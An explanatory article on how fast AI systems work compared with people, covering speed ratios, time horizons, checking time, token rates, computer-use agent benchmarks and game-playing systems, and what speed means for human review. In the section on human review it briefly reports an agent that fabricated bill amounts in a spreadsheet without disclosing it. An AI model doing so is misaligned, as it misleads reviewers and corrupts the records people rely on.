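# How fast AI systems work compared with people, and what this means for human review

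## What it means for an AI system to be faster than a person

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text, repair computer code, read medical scans and fill in forms, often in a fraction of the time a person needs. The difference in speed depends on the task, the people used for comparison, and the point at which timing ends. Many results are of no use until a person has checked them, and a faster system does not make the person check faster.

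Before using radiotherapy on a tumour in the head or neck, clinicians outline the nearby organs on a CT scan so that the radiation can spare them. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* (Costin, Marcu and Marcu, 2026) reports how long this took for 50 patients. A senior oncologist and a medical physicist, drawing by hand, needed an average of 21 minutes 20 seconds per patient. A commercial AI program needed 33 seconds, or 9 minutes 25 seconds including the time the physicist spent checking and correcting its outlines. The program alone was about 38 times as fast as the clinicians, but the gain falls to 2.27 times for a clinic that treats patients only with corrected outlines. (These times follow the paper's table, which uses minutes and seconds. The running text prints them as decimal minutes, which would not produce the ratio of 38.)

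### Wall-clock time, latency and throughput

Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a task to its end, including waiting. The speed ratio is H/A, where H is the person's wall-clock time and A is the AI system's on the same task. A ratio above 1 means the AI system is faster, and a ratio of 0.5 means it takes twice as long as the person. If someone spends time C checking and correcting the output, the ratio becomes H/(A + C). In the radiotherapy case, H is 1,280 seconds, A is 33 and C is 532. The ratio with checking is therefore 2.27, and it would rise only to 2.4 if the AI system finished instantly.

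Waiting can make up most of the wall-clock time a task takes. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* compares two ways of collecting data from the records of breast cancer patients. Five surgeons working by hand took seven months to cover 1,336 cases. Two physicians using a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) took 12 days to cover 1,734 cases, including two days of validation. Per case, the physicians were about 23 times faster in calendar time. The surgeons worked about 1,025 hours in total, or roughly five weeks of full-time work each, and the physicians about 96 hours in total, so the ratio in working hours was only about 14. A research team could use the first ratio to plan for a deadline and the second to estimate staff costs. Both ratios are rough because the two groups also differed in size and in their access to the records.

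Latency is the time it takes to complete one answer or one action. Throughput is the number of tasks finished per hour or day, by one worker or by many in parallel. An AI system can have worse latency than a person and still have much higher throughput. Suppose a clerk settles an insurance claim in 10 minutes and an AI system takes 30, so the system is a third as fast on a single claim. If 100 copies of the system run at once, they can settle 1,000 claims in five hours, while the clerk would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The system's latency is still 30 minutes, but its throughput is 200 claims an hour, compared with the clerk's six.

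People can work in parallel too, and a hundred clerks would do the same thousand claims in under two hours, but copies of a program are much easier to get than trained clerks. The example also leaves out checking. If one person must spend two minutes checking each claim before the company pays it, the thousand claims take that person about 33 hours. The company gets 30 checked claims an hour, however many copies of the program are running.

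### Why a time horizon is not a speed

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, publishes a widely quoted measure of AI progress, the time horizon of leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Because it is given in hours and minutes, it is easily mistaken for a measure of the model's speed.

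Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. Then they set AI agents to the same tasks and recorded how often each agent succeeded. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.) To each model's results they fitted the curve

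p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h the difference is zero and p is one half. The model's own running time appears nowhere in the formula.

A two-hour horizon describes tasks that take people two hours. The model may finish such a task in ten minutes or take all night. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but gives no exact times because they vary with the company that runs the model and with the set-up. Moving a model to chips that run it twice as fast would double its speed ratio but leave its horizon roughly unchanged.

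Success also varies among tasks about as long as a model's horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Doing many tasks in parallel doesn't lengthen the horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or many copies of a model could share them out. The thousand insurance claims above are likewise a short task, even though they add up to a large job. What METR means by a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers the next fault.

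### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison of an AI system's speed with a person's is fair if both did the same task to the same standard. Readers also need to know which runs were counted, how well the people knew the material, and whether the times include preparing the task and checking the result. Published speed ratios quite often fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

Even the radiotherapy ratio of 38 compares unequal amounts of work, because the program covered 39 organs in 33 seconds and the clinicians covered 10 in 21 minutes. The ratio per organ would be about 150 if every organ took the same effort, which is doubtful.

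A speed ratio can be worthless if the faster work is poor. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, researchers took about 30 hours to do one part of a medical systematic review (a study that gathers and weighs the research on a question), while six language models of early 2025 each took about five minutes. The models were about 360 times faster, but evaluators rated four of the six results bad and two average. Sometimes the faster method also gives better results. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted delineation for postoperative radiotherapy in patients with lung cancer* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024), junior doctors marked the region for radiation in 55 patients, once by hand and once by correcting an AI program's outline. Correcting took 7.05 minutes on average, against 12.39 by hand, and the corrected outlines were closer to a reference that senior oncologists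 had agreed on (an overlap of 0.745 against 0.703, where 1 is a perfect match).

Speed comparisons can easily leave out failed runs. If an AI run takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, each success takes an average of twenty minutes, plus the time someone spends finding out which runs failed. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) timed agents and hired workers on the same computer-based tasks from a range of occupations. The agents took 88.6% less time over all tasks and 88.3% less on the tasks that both sides completed, so they were about 8.8 and 8.5 times as fast, respectively. The similar ratios show that the agents were not fast merely because some of them gave up early. But neither ratio accounts for the agents' success rates, which were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the workers'.

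People also fail at tasks, but METR's time horizons use human times only from successful attempts. For the largest group of tasks, 286 of about 460 attempts qualified. Kwa and colleagues left out the rest partly because their pay scheme gave people a reason to abandon a hard task and move on to another. They acknowledge that this makes the longer tasks look shorter than they are. A speed ratio based on these times would therefore understate the AI's lead.

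Which people an AI system is compared with can matter more than any of this. Kwa and colleagues took repair jobs from METR's own code and compared the staff who maintain that code with outside contractors, who were experienced programmers but new to it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across the jobs they compared, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. An AI system that did the 81-minute repair in 20 minutes would be about four times as fast as the contractor but would take four times as long as the maintainer. Instructions also lengthen people's times on short tasks. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading what to do or working out how to submit the answer.

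Set-up includes both preparing a job and how people run the system. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, a person needed 133.8 minutes to extract 14 data items from each of 40 invented patient letters. A language model needed 46.3 minutes when it extracted the items one at a time and 3.7 minutes when it extracted them together, with over 99% accuracy either way. The model was therefore about 3 or 36 times as fast as the person on the same letters, depending on the set-up.

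Checking time varies just as much, depending on who checks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CT-based auto-segmentation of multiple target volumes for all-in-one radiotherapy*, timed two oncologists on ten patients with rectal cancer. The software drew its outlines in 11 to 13 seconds. One oncologist then spent 164 seconds correcting them and the other 671. With checking included, the speed ratio was 8.5 for the first and 2.7 for the second. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to experience and note that studies rarely measure correction time. The physicist in the head and neck study corrected the outlines against finished hand-drawn ones, which a clinic would not normally have. That may have sped up the check, or slowed it down if matching them took extra care.

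An AI system can work much faster than a person and still slow down the person who uses it. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that estimating the real gain would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the job by hand. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that workers who handed a whole task to AI tools were 17.7% slower than workers who used none, while those who used AI for a single step were 24.3% faster. Checking and repairing the output explain part of the slowdown. It would be wrong to attribute all of it to checking, because the workers chose how to use the tools, and those who handed over everything tended to know less about the task.

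### Human review and supervision

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output before anyone uses it, as the physicist does when correcting the outlines before the treatment plan depends on them. In supervision, a person watches an AI system while it acts and can stop or correct it, as an engineer does when following an agent that is changing files on a live server.

Speed affects the review of output and the supervision of agents differently. Output can wait in a queue until a reviewer gets to it, so a system with higher throughput makes the queue longer. A supervised agent does not wait, and when its latency is low, its action may take effect before the person watching has understood it. Some agents pause to check with their users before continuing, and Manus did so more often than the other agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*. During each pause, the user reviews a single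 step instead of supervising the agent as it works.

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to reach a different decision. Supervision requires the same four things, and the time for it runs out when the action takes effect. A reviewer who may comment on a result but not reject it lacks authority. Lack of information can hide errors. One agent in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* could not read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. A reviewer could catch this by checking the spreadsheet against the bills, but could hardly do so from the spreadsheet alone. Skill made a difference when Kwa and colleagues had people grade proposed code repairs. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes per repair, compared with 8 for contractors, and their scores agreed far better (correlations of 88 to 91%,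 against 50 to 60% for the contractors).

When an AI system works fast, reviewers' time is probably the first thing to run short. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to company figures reported on the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents' work came to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day, each equal to eight hours of continuous running. This puts a hard limit on review capacity, the amount of output that the available people can properly check in a given time. A researcher who spent eight hours only on review would have about ten and a half minutes to check each hour of agent work.

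## What sets an AI system's speed

A common argument holds that AI systems must run enormously faster than people because computer chips switch so much faster than nerve cells. Synapses in the human brain (the connections through which nerve cells pass signals) typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, while the clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, which is at least ten million times as fast. If that factor carried over to thinking, an AI system would do a year of a person's work in less than a second.

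### Clock speed and useful work

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) argues that a chip does nothing useful in a single tick of its clock. Its example is the A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models). Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices, and even the smallest matrix multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication big enough to make good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds.

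Many of these multiplications have to run one after another. Erdil assumes a model with about 100 layers and two multiplications in each that cannot overlap. At 100 microseconds each, these 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per pass through the model. Each pass produces one token, the unit of text a language model reads and writes, and the model must produce that token before it can start on the next. It can therefore write at most about 50 tokens a second, which is well within the range of rates at which synapses fire. Each token takes around 28 million ticks of the A100's clock.

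A chip can work on many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which raises its throughput without finishing any one of them sooner. Erdil therefore prefers to compare total arithmetic. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as an H100, the newest AI chip at the time, though the brain uses 20 watts and the H100 uses 700. Based on these figures, he saw no meaningful sense in which the models of early 2024 thought faster than people, although they were much better at doing things in parallel.

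Several commenters on the post agreed that the factor of ten million was wrong but disputed the rest. One pointed out that a single neuron firing is not a useful piece of thinking either, so the comparison is flawed on both sides. The same commenter distrusted the figure of 10^15 because it describes activity inside the brain, and a process that needs less computation might produce the same thoughts. Fifty tokens a second is also about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, which the commenter put at 100 times a developer's usual output, leaving quality aside. Erdil replied that AI systems can be faster than people, though nowhere near ten million times, and that the comparison must account for the quality of the thinking. Once quality is considered, the disagreement is about particular tasks, and clock speed does little to settle it.

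An engineer who works on AI chips argued that clock speed could matter on different hardware. The engineer estimated that a model with a separate multiplying circuit for each of its 175 billion connections could run one to two million times as fast as the brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Another participant objected that a single chip with enough circuits for a brain would be more than a kilometre across, and that even signals moving at the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer proposed linking some 10,000 smaller chips optically instead, but conceded that nobody would build such a machine because the same silicon would make more money running slower systems on shared hardware. Whether or not the design would work, today's speeds do seem to depend on what customers will pay for as well as on physics.

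One commenter in the discussion wrote that whenever people have got AI to do a task, it has done the task "far far faster" than they do. One reply was that this is an exaggeration that lumps very different gaps together. Computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people, but a model writing 50 tokens a second is only about 20 times as fast as a quick typist. Speed also trades off against quality, since a model with fewer layers writes faster but worse. Erdil's counterexample was the chess programs of 1997, which on ordinary computers matched the best players only when given far more time. He also suspected that the claim is circular, because people tend to announce that AI can do a task only once it does it well in a reasonable time.

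A weaker version may survive these objections, namely that if a machine-learning system can do a task at human level, someone can make it do that task significantly faster than a person. One commenter went further and expected future systems to do all the work of founding a company 10 to 100 times as fast as a human founder, except when waiting for other people, though this might be decades away. A single task that AI does well but slowly would refute the strong version, and measurements of agents operating ordinary computers include several such tasks.

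### Tokens per second and words per minute

If a token is three quarters of an English word, 100 tokens a second is 4,500 words a minute, compared with about 60 for a quick typist. Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second is 2,250 words a minute. Hardly anyone reads that fast, although Erdil calls it not too far from human reading speed. These word counts assume ordinary English prose, and code or unusual words take more tokens.

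Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so useful text often arrives more slowly than the model generates tokens. Suppose a model writes 900 tokens of reasoning and then a 100-token answer, at 100 tokens a second. The user has 75 words after ten seconds, an average of 450 words a minute.

The rate also depends on how many people share the hardware. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training) from memory, which takes the same time whether the chip is serving one user or a hundred. Companies therefore group requests into a batch and generate one token for each request at a time. A larger batch requires the chip to do more arithmetic and read more stored conversation before anyone's next token appears. If a lone user gets a token every 10 milliseconds, but 50 users sharing the chip each get one every 25 milliseconds, the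 rate per user falls from 100 tokens a second to 40, while the chip's total output rises from 100 to 2,000. Erdil's figures for the A100 reflect a similar trade-off. A tiny multiplication finishes in 4.5 microseconds but leaves most of the chip idle, while one that uses the chip well takes more than 20 times as long.

Low-latency hardware shortens the time spent fetching weights from memory. The chip maker Cerebras, for example, builds very large processors that hold weights on the chip itself, close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* discusses a 2025 test in which Cerebras hardware ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights at 1,500 tokens a second, or 67,500 words a minute. The model finished its task in about a second and a half, a 20-fold speed-up.

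A speed of 1,500 tokens a second is 30 times the rate Erdil derived about a year earlier, so his limit of 20 milliseconds per token applies to GPUs run economically, not to language models in general. His objection to counting ticks still holds, because even at this speed a clock running at a billion ticks a second would tick about 670,000 times per token.

The same essay argues that generation could become much faster still through changes such as shorter reasoning, smaller models trained to imitate large ones, chips run at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, and chips with a single model's weights permanently wired in. Its author would not be surprised if these changes together cut the second and a half to about 10 milliseconds, but doubts that anyone would need that speed. The estimate assumes that all the savings can be combined, which the essay does not demonstrate. Even so, it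 gives reason to doubt that human thinking speed is a natural limit for machines.

Agents at work in 2026 ran at far lower rates than the Cerebras test. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured agents that operate a computer through its screen, dividing the tokens each agent wrote by the time spent on the agent's side. Each model was measured on long tasks it had solved at every reasoning setting. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 42 to 48 tokens a second, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 15 to 21, or roughly 680 to 960 words a minute. The models probably generate text faster than this, because the measured time also includes sending each request, reading the screenshot and running the agent's own software.

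### How long a task takes an agent

An agent works in a loop. It receives the current state of a file, website or screen, writes some reasoning and a command, and waits while the command takes effect. The time for a whole task is then

T = N × (k / r + w)

where N is the number of steps, k is the number of tokens the model writes per step, r is its rate in tokens per second, and w is the wait for the environment (the program, website or computer the agent is acting on) at each step.

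Suppose an agent does a task in 20 steps. In each step it writes 200 tokens at 100 tokens a second and waits 3 seconds, so each step takes 5 seconds and the task takes 100. A chip that doubled the writing speed would cut the total to 80 seconds, and an infinitely fast chip would cut it only to 60, because the waiting would remain. If the agent did the task in 10 such steps instead, it would need 50 seconds on the original chip.

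The formula leaves out the time a model takes to read its input before writing the first token. This hardly matters for a short question. But an agent's input can include long instructions and many earlier screenshots, and reading them can take longer than writing the next command. One can add reading time as a term inside the brackets, or define r as an effective rate that includes it, as Aggarwal and colleagues do. Running many copies of the agent does not change T.

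### Computer use through a screen

The formula is harder to apply to agents that work through a screen, because even a small job takes several steps. The agent looks at a screenshot, chooses a mouse click or a keystroke, and then looks at a new screenshot. Much of the evidence on the speed of these agents comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 test tasks in everyday desktop programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor.

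*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026), which first appeared in June 2025, reports that on 39 OSWorld tasks, two leading open-source agents could take tens of minutes to do work that takes people a few minutes. Changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took an agent 12 minutes. Abhyankar and colleagues did not time anyone for this comparison, but they estimate that a person with basic computer skills would need less than 30 seconds, which would make the agent at least 24 times slower.

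The step-by-step timings are more reliable, and they show how the agents spent their time. On one task, setting up a remote login with access to a single folder, an agent called Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, or about 48 seconds a step. Across all 39 tasks, it spent 53% of its time planning what to do and 34% judging whether its last action had worked. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took just over 3% of its time, and about 1% for the other agent, GTA1, so a faster desktop computer would have saved almost no time.

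The model spent most of the planning time processing its input. At every step the agents sent it a record of all previous steps, including screenshots, so the input kept growing and a late step could take three times as long as an early one. A job with twice as many steps therefore takes more than twice as long. Agents also took unnecessary steps. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand the shortest sequence of actions for every OSWorld task and compared it with the recorded runs of 16 agents. Even the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as they needed.

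Liu, Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in *OSExpert* (March 2026), using harder tasks and more skilled people. They wrote 113 tasks in professional software and timed experts who knew the tasks and had practised them. The experts averaged between 11 and 48 seconds, depending on the program and type of task. Five existing agents averaged between 83 and 1,260 seconds. Liu and colleagues describe the agents as 5 to 50 times slower, though the individual averages in their results range from about 3 to 71 times slower.

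Most of these times are for failed attempts, because Liu and colleagues timed every attempt and the five agents succeeded on no more than 10% of tasks in any category. The agents often kept trying until they reached a cap of 30 steps. OSExpert, an agent that first explores a program and stores the procedures that work there, needed only 27 to 44 seconds. Planning a whole task at once instead of replanning at every step saved it 2 to 14 seconds, and stopping early on tasks it had already failed to learn saved 26 to 62 seconds. In one text editor, it averaged 41 to 44 seconds, slightly less than the human experts' 48, but it succeeded on only 37% of the tasks.

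Counting only successes removes this problem. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) contains 2,910 very short tasks on web pages, such as choosing a date or filtering a table, with a program to check each result. The human baseline is the shorter of one person's two attempts at each task, which averaged 4.8 seconds. On the tasks that the agents completed, the fastest combination of model and input took 3.7 times as long as the person and the slowest took 21.5 times as long, giving speed ratios of 0.27 and 0.05.

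The fastest agent used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and saw screenshots with numbered labels on everything it could click. Agents with these labels typically needed no more steps than the person did, so they were slower mainly because each step took longer. The slowest agent used the older GPT-5 mini and saw screenshots without labels. It took 71.8 seconds per successful task because it needed 3.6 times as many steps as the person on average, and each step took several times as long. On a separate set of harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model from Anthropic, took 67.4 seconds per successful task, compared with 7.1 seconds for the person.

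The human times make people look faster than they usually are, since they come from someone's better attempt at a task they had just seen. Guan and colleagues also note that their set-up may underestimate how well the models do with their makers' own computer-use software. Even so, these agents did the tasks correctly and took several times as long as a person. This refutes the claim that AI is always far faster at whatever it can do, but not the weaker claim that it can be far faster.

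### GPT-6 Astra and the human reference time

By September 2026, one agent had apparently overtaken people on OSWorld. Aggarwal and colleagues ran 56 combinations of model, agent software and reasoning setting on identical virtual computers. They timed each agent from when it received its instruction until it finished or reached its limit. The times exclude task setup and automatic scoring, and no person checked the work.

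GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, scored 90.8% with partial credit and solved 87.2% of the tasks completely. It took an average of 89.5 seconds per task, including failures, and this average varied by about two seconds across five complete runs. OSWorld reported in 2024 that people scored 72.36%, with a median time of 111.94 seconds. Taken at face value, these times make Astra 1.25 times as fast as people.

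This ratio compares Astra's mean time on 50 tasks with the human median on all 369. A few long tasks usually pull a mean above the median, so the ratio probably understates Astra's speed relative to people. The effect of using fewer tasks is harder to guess. Aggarwal and colleagues dropped the tasks that need live internet services, which left 295, and then picked 50 that best reproduced the pattern of scores among AI agents. People might be quicker or slower on those 50 than on the original set. The people timed in 2024 also scored below 75%, which suggests that they had not practised like the experts in *OSExpert*. The comparison supports the claim that Astra is more accurate than those people and takes a similar amount of time. Showing that Astra is faster would require human times on the same 50 tasks.

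Other agents in the test were accurate but slow. Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored 89.6% at its maximum reasoning setting and took 444 seconds per task, about four times the human median. Astra at its high setting reached the same score in 101 seconds per task.

On OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark with much longer jobs, Astra at high effort scored 75.0% and took 914 seconds per task, or just over 15 minutes. Aggarwal and colleagues give no human time to compare with this figure, so we can't calculate a speed ratio, but we can use it to test the formula. Astra sends clicks and keystrokes to the computer in batches, and it averaged 51.3 batches per task on OSWorld 2.0 and 6.5 on OSWorld. If each batch counts as a step, a step took 17.8 seconds on the long jobs and 15.5 on the short ones. The long jobs took nine times as long almost entirely because they had eight times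 as many steps.

### Why some agents finish sooner

Astra's average OSWorld task at low effort took about 90 seconds, of which about 85% was model time and 15% was waiting for the computer. The task involved 5.9 steps of 269 tokens each. At an effective 21 tokens a second, the model took about 13 seconds per step, and the wait of 2.4 seconds brought the total to 15.3. (These figures necessarily add up, because the effective rate is calculated from the same timings.) Aggarwal and colleagues also estimated how long the agents with known token counts would take if every model wrote 100 tokens a second and the recorded time on the computer's side stayed the same. Under those conditions, Astra's task would take about 30 seconds.

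They conclude that fast agents write fewer tokens, rather than writing tokens faster. At high effort on OSWorld 2.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote tokens faster than Astra but took more than three times as long, because it wrote five times as many. This pattern is less reliable when agents' scores differ or when they take very different numbers of steps. The table shows Aggarwal and colleagues' averages for 50 OSWorld tasks.

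| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Batches of actions | Tokens written | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 14.0 | 1,795 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 5.9 | 1,579 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 16.6 | 1,564 | 127 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 87.6% | 37.2 | 8,789 | 348 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 11.7 | 10,435 | 444 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low | 33.6% | 39.5 | 1,598 | 492 |
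| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, medium | 57.6% | 28.3 | 4,125 | 268 |

Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote almost the same number of tokens at low effort, but they took 90, 127 and 492 seconds respectively. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 37 seconds longer than Astra and sent nearly 11 more batches. If each batch added the same 2.4 seconds of waiting, the extra batches would account for about 25 of those 37 seconds.

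Gemini 3 Flash Preview took less time when it reasoned more. Moving from low to medium effort raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut its time from 492 seconds to 268, although it wrote more than twice as many tokens. At low effort, the agent kept repeating actions that did not work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it, and it called the model 56 times per task, compared with 32.5 at medium effort. Each call took 8 to 9 seconds at either setting, even though a call at medium effort produced over four times as many tokens. Most of the time per call was evidently fixed, so the agent finished sooner by reasoning more in each call and making fewer calls.

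More reasoning takes more time but does not always improve results much. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium effort, but took 127 seconds at low and 250 at medium. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, moving from low to medium effort raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9% and lengthened the average task from 23 minutes to 34. High effort added another 17 minutes but less than half a percentage point.

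An agent can also save steps by doing more in each one. When Aggarwal and colleagues allowed Astra only one action between screenshots, at its highest reasoning setting, its average time rose from 127 seconds to 183 and its score stayed the same. The time an agent takes on the same task also varies by chance between runs. Astra completed one spreadsheet task, cleaning up a list of film titles, in all five runs. In one run it entered formulas for successive rows, which took seven batches of actions and 97 seconds. In another it selected the whole column and entered one formula for all of it, which took two batches and 40 seconds.

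The software around the model also affects speed. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, took 74 seconds per task at low effort when it received screenshots through a direct connection and 145 seconds when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's agent software. The slower set-up scored higher, 75.6% against 61.8%. At high effort, Codex again took about twice as long, 325 seconds against 161, but scored slightly lower. A speed figure for a model is therefore incomplete without the agent software and reasoning setting used. It may also go out of date, since the companies that serve these models can change their speed at any time.

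Aggarwal and colleagues then tried to remove the waiting. Standard test software takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, including a fixed two-second pause. They built a version that returns the screenshot within 28 milliseconds. With Astra at low effort, the computer's processing time per task fell from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but the total time per task rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.

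The new screenshots often arrived before the program on the screen had reacted. In one run, Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that did not show it, and requested a second one 5.8 seconds later. A pause of about a tenth of a second would have been enough. Over a whole task, Astra took 8.2 steps instead of 5.9, which added 18 seconds of model time, and requested nearly four more seconds of pauses. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the poor timing to training that did not include screens that respond at different speeds.

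## Speed in games

Games avoid several problems that make other speed comparisons hard to trust. Both sides play the same game by the same clock, and the result shows who played better, so there is no need to check separately whether a fast program met the same standard. But the speed ratio is of little use in a real-time game, because both players take exactly as long as the game lasts and the ratio is always 1. The players differ in how much they can see, decide and do in that time.

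### Chess and thinking time

A chess clock gives each player a fixed amount of thinking time, from a few minutes to several hours. A program gets stronger with more time because it can look further ahead, but each further step costs more than the last. A chess position offers around 35 legal moves. A program that examined all of them, at n positions a second for t seconds, would see roughly d moves ahead, where

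d = log(n · t) / log 35

and a move means a move by either player. Looking one move further takes 35 times as long. Now take a player who considers only the three most promising moves each time, so that one more move of depth takes only three times as long. A three-hour allowance is 36 times as long as a five-minute one. It gains the exhaustive program about one move of depth and the selective player more than three. Real programs also discard many moves, which narrows the gap, but the example shows why extra time could help a person more than a program.

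If so, programs should have beaten people first at short time limits and later at long ones. One participant in the discussion of Erdil's essay on clock speeds said that early chess programs had a chance only in quick games, where people had no time to plan deeply, and that people kept their lead longest in correspondence chess, where players can analyse a position at great length. The participant thought programs probably took the lead there some time after 1997, but offered this as a general understanding and cited no match results.

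In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Programs on ordinary computers were clearly weaker, with ratings of 2400 to 2500 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. Erdil thought they would have overtaken Deep Blue if given enough extra time. The participant doubted this, partly because a home computer at the time might have had 16 megabytes of memory, and more time stops helping once the memory is full.

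The two also imagined different matches. Erdil gave the extra time only to the program, while the participant gave it to both sides and expected the person to win. Another commenter noted that slow superhuman chess is almost trivial in Erdil's version, because people knew long before 1997 how to write an exhaustive search, which could beat anyone if given unlimited time.

Whether a program can play as well as a person may depend on the deadline. The program might be ahead at five minutes and the person at five days. This is a further problem for the claim that AI is always faster once it can do a task, which Erdil already suspected was circular.

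### OpenAI Five and reaction time

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. The game advances 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes and doesn't pause while a player thinks. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI developed in 2018 and 2019, used five copies of a neural network, one per hero.

OpenAI (2018) reported that the June 2018 version of OpenAI Five took 150 to 170 actions a minute, with a theoretical maximum of 450, and reacted in 80 milliseconds on average, which the company acknowledged was faster than people. Before a public match that August, OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds. It saw no evidence that this changed the system's play, and thought the reason was that the system's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. This was the developer's own impression and not the result of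 a controlled test.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version of OpenAI Five. The system received information from the game four frames at a time, and the game ran for another four frames while the network computed its response. It therefore took 5 to 8 frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, to react to something unexpected. People take about 250 milliseconds to react in laboratory tests and probably longer in a real game. Skipping frames brought the system's reaction time closer to a human's, but it also saved computation, so fairness was not the only reason for it.

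In April 2019 this version beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. People abandoned 3,140 of those games, some before play began, but it still won 99.0% of the rest.

Reflexes probably explain little of OpenAI Five's improvement. In late August 2018, weeks after OpenAI announced the longer delay, the system lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 championship. The version that beat OG reacted about as slowly but had trained for many more months. It still had an advantage over people because it received all the visible information at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it. The match also used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules determined which items the system bought. So the result shows that a system with roughly human reaction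 times could beat the best team at a restricted form of the game.

### The dispute over AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). In December 2018 AlphaStar, a system from the AI company DeepMind, played five-game matches against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won both 5–0. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's rate at 600 APM over any 5 seconds and 300 over any minute. When DeepMind published the matches in January 2019, many players objected that AlphaStar had won by speed and precision that no person could match.

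*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) in its second game against MaNa, who averaged 270. Its highest rate over five seconds was 495 APM, against MaNa's 615. These figures seem to favour DeepMind, but the two peaks involved different kinds of action. MaNa reached his early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, giving precise orders to individual units. The cap allowed this because a system could act slowly for most of a minute and then take 50 actions in five seconds.

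Korzekwa therefore looked at combat separately, using the five MaNa games and 15 games between human professionals. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but typically peaked at 200 to 350 during it, and one won a game with a combat peak of only 215. After allowing for repeated clicks and orders unrelated to the battle, he could not confidently say that any of them had passed 400 to 450 in a fight. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 for five seconds 14 times, and its lowest peak in a game it won against MaNa was just under 500.

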